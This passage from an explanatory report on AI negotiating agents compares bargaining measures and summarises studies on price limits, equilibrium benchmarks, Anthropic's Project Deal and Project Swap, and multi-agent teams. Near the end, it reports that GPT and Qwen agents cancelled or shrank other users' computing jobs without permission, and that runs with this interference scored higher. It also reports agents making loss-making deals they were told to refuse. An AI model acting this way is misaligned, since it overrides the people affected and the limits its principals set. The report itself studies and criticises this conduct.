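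Sanctions work best when the parties will meet again and a breach is easy to see. They harm honest partners when an accident looks like a breach. If 5 per cent of honest deliveries arrive late enough to look like a breach, and an agent never again deals with anyone it suspects, 64 per cent of its honest partnerships will end within 20 deals. Temporary punishment would save many of them, but it would also penalise cheaters less. The choice between permanent and temporary punishment therefore involves the same tradeoff that Stastny and colleagues describe, between cooperating with many kinds of counterpart and resisting exploitation.

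A limit enforced outside the model is more dependable, because an ordinary program can reject any price above it, whatever the counterpart writes. Pactum's *How I Negotiated My Way To Being ‘Most Valuable’*, by an entrant in the MIT competition, recommends using the model for language and conventional code for arithmetic and limits. Pactum sells negotiation software, so it has an interest in this advice, but the salt sale supports the recommendation. A simple check would have stopped the buyer from paying $6.50 when its limit was $6.17.

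If the limit is the most the principal would pay, enforcing it blocks no worthwhile deals. But it would not stop a manipulative seller from pushing a buyer with a $2.00 limit up to $1.99. A developer can set a lower cap, such as $1.60, and keep the real limit out of the model's instructions so that no opponent can extract it. The buyer then can't make a deal with any seller whose minimum price is above $1.60, which is 40 per cent of sellers if their minimum prices are spread evenly from $1.00 to $2.00.

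The right cap also depends on what the principal meant. In an example from Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation*, a user hoped to spend $500 on an iPhone that usually cost $1,000, and the agent bought it for $900. A cap of $500 would have prevented the purchase, but it might have left the user without a phone. Asking the user to approve any price above $500 would avoid both mistakes, but an honest seller might find another buyer during the delay.

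## Measuring how well agents bargain for the people they represent

A user whose agent bought an iPhone for $900 cannot tell from the price alone whether the agent bargained well. That also depends on what the seller would have accepted, what the phone was worth to the user, and whether the agent drove away a cheaper seller. Researchers use several measures to judge bargaining, and an agent can score well on one while serving its user badly.

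### Six measures

In the table below, g₁ and g₂ are the two sides' gains compared with no agreement, and n₁ and n₂ are their gains under the Nash solution. V₁(π₁, π₂) is the first side's average gain when the two sides follow policies π₁ and π₂.

| Measure | Formula | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Deal rate | Deals ÷ negotiations | Whether the deals were worth making |
| Surplus share | Sum of g₁ ÷ sum of (g₁ + g₂), over completed deals | The deals that failed |
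| Total welfare | Sum of (g₁ + g₂), over all negotiations | Who received the gains |
| Closeness to the Nash solution | √(g₁g₂ ÷ n₁n₂), averaged over negotiations where a deal was possible | Which side fell short |
| Regret | Highest V₁(π′, π₂) for any policy π′, minus V₁(π₁, π₂) | Whether both sides could do better by changing together |
| Cross-play score | Average result over pairs of agents from different training runs | What those runs have in common |

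Suppose three buying agents each negotiate with the same ten sellers. The firm buyer holds out for 80 per cent of the surplus and loses many sellers. The even buyer splits the surplus equally and loses one small deal. The yielding buyer settles for 40 per cent and never walks away. In the tenth negotiation, the lowest price the seller can accept is 30 cents above the highest the buyer can pay, so no price suits both. The table gives gains in cents, with the buyer's first.

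| Negotiation | Surplus | Firm buyer | Even buyer | Yielding buyer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 80, 20 | 50, 50 | 40, 60 |
| 2 | 100 | No deal | 50, 50 | 40, 60 |
| 3 | 80 | 64, 16 | 40, 40 | 32, 48 |
| 4 | 80 | No deal | 40, 40 | 32, 48 |
| 5 | 60 | 48, 12 | 30, 30 | 24, 36 |
| 6 | 60 | No deal | 30, 30 | 24, 36 |
| 7 | 40 | 32, 8 | 20, 20 | 16, 24 |
| 8 | 40 | No deal | 20, 20 | 16, 24 |
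| 9 | 20 | No deal | No deal | 8, 12 |
| 10 | −30 | No deal | No deal | −30, 0 |

The same results produce very different rankings:

| Measure | Firm buyer | Even buyer | Yielding buyer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deal rate | 40% | 80% | 100% |
| Deal rate where a deal was possible | 44% | 89% | 100% |
| Buyer's share of the surplus in completed deals | 80% | 50% | 37% |
| Total welfare, out of a possible 580 cents | 280 | 560 | 550 |
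| Closeness to the Nash solution | 0.36 | 0.89 | 0.98 |
| Buyer's total gain, in cents | 224 | 280 | 202 |

The firm buyer has by far the best surplus share but the lowest total welfare, because it loses five deals worth 300 cents in total. Its principal would have earned 56 cents more with the even buyer. The yielding buyer has a perfect deal rate only because it also bought at a loss in the tenth negotiation. It also comes closest to the Nash solution but earns its principal the least. The Nash product treats both sides alike, so a principal who relied on it would not notice that the seller got most of the money.

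Some studies instead report the average difference from an even split, with a plus or minus sign to show which side did better. Differences in opposite directions then cancel, so a buyer that takes 90 per cent of the surplus in half of its deals and 10 per cent in the rest has an average of zero.

Regret measures how much more an agent could have earned by playing differently. Against these ten sellers, the even buyer earned 280 cents, so the firm buyer's regret is at least 56 cents and the yielding buyer's at least 78. A fourth policy might have earned more. Researchers who estimate regret by training a best response can also underestimate it, because a poorly trained response will show little improvement and make the agent look better than it is.

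Agents can also have zero regret and still do terribly, as in the sealed-offer equilibrium where the two sides almost never trade. Two honest agents capture the whole surplus in that game, but each has a regret of 2.8 cents, because it could raise its average gain from 8.3 to 11.1 cents by shading its offers. The other side's exploitability is also 2.8 cents, although the shading would reduce that side's average gain by 4.6 cents.

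Suppose a developer trains pairs of agents for the B-or-S game four times. Two runs settle on B, with a total payoff of 5, and two settle on S, with a total of 4, so the self-play average is 4.5. To calculate the cross-play score, the developer matches Player 1 from each run with Player 2 from each of the other runs. Only four of these 12 pairings settle on the same option, and the average total falls to 1.5. Even this test may be too easy, because runs by one developer share an algorithm, a reward and often a base model.

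None of the six measures covers honesty, which needs its own score, such as the judges' ratings described earlier.

### Choosing a benchmark

Whether 28 cents per negotiation is a good result for a buyer depends on the benchmark. The most demanding benchmark is a cooperative solution, such as Nash's, calculated from both sides' true values. It shows how much value the parties left unclaimed, but that shortfall can include losses that no agent could have avoided. When both sides' price limits are spread evenly between $1.00 and $2.00, for example, agents with private limits can capture at most 84 per cent of the possible surplus. Two agents that capture 80 per cent have therefore missed a fifth of the total but only about a twentieth of what was attainable.

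A computed equilibrium takes the hidden information into account, but the game must be simple enough to solve, and many bargaining games have several equilibria with very different divisions. An equilibrium share is also the right target only if the opponent plays its equilibrium strategy. Against an opponent that gives in easily, an agent that only matched its equilibrium share would get less than it could.

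Human pairs are a useful benchmark when nobody can solve the game, and they show a principal what it might get by negotiating in person. The self-play agent in the study by Li and colleagues outscored its human counterparts but scored lower than people did against each other. The benchmark depends on who the people are and what the researchers pay them. Matching it also doesn't show that agents bargain well, because the people may have bargained poorly.

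### Nine models against an equilibrium

Liang and Xu judged nine language models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba against a computed equilibrium in 9,840 negotiations. A seller makes goods for $30 a unit, and a buyer resells them for $60. They negotiate a quantity *q* and a total payment *T*. Only the buyer knows whether demand will average 80 units or 40. The seller's profit is *T* − 30*q*, and the buyer's is 60 times its expected sales, minus *T*.

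If demand is normally distributed with the study's standard deviation of 10, the best contract for a high-demand buyer is 80 units, which creates an expected surplus of about $2,161. A payment of $3,480 would split the surplus evenly. The best contract for a low-demand buyer is 40 units, with an expected surplus of about $961. A high-demand buyer therefore has a reason to pretend that demand is low.

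The benchmark is the game's perfect Bayesian equilibrium, in which players settle in the first or second round. The models received the payoff formulas, the probabilities and both sides' discount factors, but not the equilibrium strategy, so the study tests how well they use a description of the game rather than whether they can infer that description themselves.

When each model bargained with a copy of itself, 98.9 per cent of negotiations ended in agreement. The models captured 95.4 per cent of the possible surplus if delay costs nothing, but 66.2 per cent after discounting, compared with 96.4 per cent in equilibrium. The choice between these two measures can reverse a ranking:

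| Model | Average rounds | Surplus captured, ignoring delay | Surplus captured, after discounting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.45 | 98.7% | 79.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 2.68 | 98.2% | 76.9% |
| Qwen3-Max | 3.75 | 98.7% | 50.8% |

Liang and Xu give the loss as 21 to 34 per cent in one place and 25 to 39 per cent in another. The lower range matches the loss from delay alone, and the higher also includes failed deals and poor terms. Both losses may be irrelevant to a real firm because a round between language models takes seconds, so Liang and Xu treat the discounted figures as a stress test. An evaluator should discount by what the principal actually loses from delay, which may differ from the discount factor in the agent's prompt.

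The high agreement rate also includes deals that lost money for one side. Such deals made up 36 per cent of negotiations for GPT-4o-mini and 20 per cent for Qwen2.5-14B, neither of which reasons at length before answering. Each company's strongest model made none. All the models had instructions to refuse these deals, so the failures are another reason to enforce limits outside the model.

Self-play is a poor guide to bargaining strength. When models bargained with copies of themselves, buyers captured an average of 40 per cent of the surplus for OpenAI's models, 50 per cent for Google's and 70 per cent for Alibaba's. Qwen3-Max buyers took 91 per cent, which might mean that the model is very good at buying or bad at selling, and self-play cannot distinguish the two.

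Liang and Xu therefore paired the three companies' strongest models with each other in both roles. All 1,440 negotiations ended in agreement. Qwen3-Max kept only 27 per cent of the surplus as a seller, and as a buyer it took 61 per cent against Gemini 3 Pro, so much of its success as a buyer against itself came from its weakness as a seller. Gemini 3 Pro, which had split the surplus almost evenly with itself, took 67 per cent as a buyer and 48 per cent as a seller. A cross-play score based on agreement or total welfare would have missed most of these differences. Newer models have since replaced these, and the ranking of companies may have changed.

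Whether an agreement seems fair also depends on the benchmark. When the buyer was much less patient than the seller, the buyer's equilibrium share was about 13 per cent, but the models' buyers got 40 per cent. When the buyer was much more patient, the equilibrium share was 91 per cent, but the models' buyers got 71 per cent. The models' agreements were closer to an even split than theory predicts. A principal whose agent was the more patient side might reasonably complain, since a patient seller got 60 per cent instead of about 87.

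Liang and Xu conclude that capability mainly affects how much value a negotiation creates, while patience mainly affects how the parties divide it. Capability accounts for 66 per cent of the explained variation in efficiency, and patience for 90 per cent of the explained variation in shares. But all the factors together explain only 7 per cent of the total variation in efficiency and 15 per cent of the total variation in shares, so a principal cannot predict a single deal from the model and the prompt.

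### Whether the agent knew what its principal wanted

In the supply-chain study, each agent had a payoff formula that specified exactly what its principal wanted. Real principals have to explain what they want, and may do it badly. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested agents that traded real belongings on behalf of 69 of the company's employees. Claude interviewed each person for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell or buy, and at what prices. Each person's agent then had $100 to spend and traded on the company's messaging system without consulting anyone.

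The researchers ran four copies of the market in parallel. In two of them, Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's strongest model, represented everyone. In the other two, each person had an even chance of being represented by Opus or by Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model. Only one of the four markets, an all-Opus one, led to real exchanges, with 186 deals worth just over $4,000. The price comparison uses all 782 deals across the four markets.

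For the same item, Opus sellers got $2.68 more than Haiku sellers, and Opus buyers paid $2.45 less than Haiku buyers (*p* = 0.030 and 0.015). Each difference is about an eighth of the average price of $20.05. One owner's broken folding bicycle sold to the same buyer for $65 when Opus was the seller's agent and $38 when Haiku was. Anthropic notes that the deals did not occur at random, so the estimates may be too high if Opus was also better at finding good opportunities.

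A higher price moves money from the buyer to the seller, so these results show how the surplus was split, not whether total welfare rose. Opus users also completed about two more deals each than Haiku users, but they may have taken some of those deals from Haiku users who wanted the same items. There were 186 deals in the real all-Opus market and an average of about 199 in the other three, so there is no sign that giving everyone the stronger model increased trade.

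The people with weaker agents did not seem to notice. On a seven-point scale where 4 means fair to both sides, participants gave Opus deals an average of 4.05 and Haiku deals 4.06. Satisfaction did not differ significantly either. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 preferred their Haiku results, a difference that could easily be chance. Participants saw the results of all four markets before answering, so many missed the disadvantage even when they could compare results directly. Customer satisfaction is therefore a poor substitute for measuring prices.

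Telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no statistically significant effect on the chance of a sale or on what buyers paid. Aggressive sellers did get about $6 more per item, but nearly all of this came from their higher asking prices. With so few participants, the study could have missed a moderate effect, and it tested only general instructions about style. Prompts can still matter. In the supply-chain study, stating a particular discount factor in the prompt affected the split more than the choice of model did.

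These prices don't measure whether people got things they wanted. One agent bought its principal a snowboard identical to one the person already owned. That purchase raises the deal rate, and it would count as a success on price if the agent had haggled well.

Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026) measured this problem more directly. Employees in six offices each brought a book to give away and spent about five minutes telling Claude what they liked to read. Their agents then traded the books on an open floor. Each person also ranked ten books, and this ranking agreed with their agent's on 61 per cent of pairs. Ten books make 45 pairs, so the agent ordered about 27 correctly, while random guessing would get 22 or 23. Anthropic considers this surprisingly good for such a short chat, though the agent still ordered about 18 pairs incorrectly.

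The agents traded well, but the market fell short, mainly because they lacked information about the people they represented. Across dozens of repeats of each market with different models and instructions, the model again affected negotiating results more than the instructions did.

To separate losses caused by poor information from losses caused by poor bargaining, a builder can score each deal twice, once using the agent's beliefs about what the person values and once using the person's actual values. Suppose a reader values three available books at 10, 6 and 2, but the agent believes the values are 6, 10 and 2. If the agent gets the second book, the deal scores 10 by the agent's beliefs, the highest possible, but only 6 by the reader's values. All four lost points come from the mistaken beliefs. If the agent gets the third book instead, the reader loses eight points, four from the mistaken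 beliefs and four because the agent failed to get the second book. Better bargaining can recover only the latter four. A longer interview with the reader could reduce the loss from mistaken beliefs, and might be cheaper than a stronger model.

### When every user has a separate agent

An agent that understands its user may still produce a poor result if everyone else has an agent too. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compares a single agent that serves all the simulated users with a team in which each user has a separate agent. The tests covered up to five recent models in 77 scenarios across four environments. The table shows results from three of the environments, with Claude Opus 5 as the model and agents that could message each other.

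| What the users shared | Measure | Separate agents | One agent for everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| An overnight computing budget | Value of completed work, relative to the best possible | 30% | 64% |
| A queue for merging code before a deadline | Value of merged changes, relative to the best possible | 81% | 92% |
| A clinic's full appointment calendar | Urgent patients seen in time, with displaced patients rebooked | 70.5% | 84.3% |

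In the fourth environment, people shared a food order or a booking, and one user made a particular request, such as ordering only a side dish. The single agent honoured the request about twice as often as the teams did.

The causes and remedies differed. In the computing environment, many agents never acted. As teams grew from 4 to 16, the share of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66 to 10 per cent. Adding a leader with no jobs of its own helped at every team size. When the leader also had instructions to rank jobs by value, teams of 4 and 8 did better than the single agent, but teams of 16 did not. In the merge queue, telling everyone the order of priority and dropping the last change raised the result to 97 per cent.

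The clinic's agents often had the facts they needed but booked urgent patients too late or sent them elsewhere. Success rose from 70.5 to 95.3 per cent when agents were told to insist on a same-day appointment, act on information from other callers and finish the booking before ending the call. This is higher than the single agent's 84.3 per cent, but the single agent had not received these instructions.

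Group orders went wrong because agents paid before reading their messages. The request had reached the paying agent's inbox in at least 94 per cent of completed orders, but the agent had seen it in only 47 to 67 per cent. When the researchers reran failed Opus 5 orders and blocked payment until the agent had read everything, 73 per cent honoured the request, compared with 46 per cent when they reran the orders without the block. Allowing only a leader to pay made almost no difference here.

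These environments differ from a sale because an agent can often take what it wants without anyone's consent. In experiments by Paliskara and colleagues, GPT and Qwen agents cancelled or shrank other users' computing jobs without permission about four to seven times per run. Runs with this interference usually scored higher, so an evaluator who looked only at total welfare would reward it. The researchers used a language model to judge consent and did not check its judgements against people's, but the pattern is a good reason to report each user's result alongside the total.

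The single agent is also a benchmark that rivals may be unable to use in practice. It sees every user's request and has no other agent to hide information from. Two companies negotiating a price would first have to trust the same agent with their price limits and agree on how it should weigh their interests.

### A checklist for claims about bargaining agents

Suppose a developer announces that its buying agent captures 80 per cent of the surplus. The questions below are listed in the order to ask them, because a bad answer to an early one can make the later ones irrelevant.

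1. Whose values produced the score? The researchers may have used what people actually wanted, what people told the agent, or numbers they wrote into a prompt. With numbers from a prompt, the result covers bargaining skill alone, and somebody still has to test whether the agent can learn what its principal wants.

2. Which information was hidden, and from whom? If both sides knew everything, the agent never had to infer a limit or doubt a claim. If a profitable deal always existed, it never had to recognise when to leave. The answer also determines how much of the surplus any agent could have captured.

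3. Who were the opponents? A high share may reflect a weak or familiar seller. Look for several opponents, including some that lie or refuse to budge, and for results in both roles, which the 15,000-negotiation tournament described earlier provided.

4. Were the agents trained separately? Even separate runs by one developer may share a convention that no outsider follows. Agents from other companies provide a better test, particularly if they can adapt during the negotiation.

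5. Which failures did the researchers count? Ask for the average gain over all negotiations, with zero for a failed one and a negative number for a deal at a loss, and for the deal rate where a deal was possible. Counted this way, the firm buyer with its 80 per cent share earns 22 cents per negotiation, and the even buyer earns 28.
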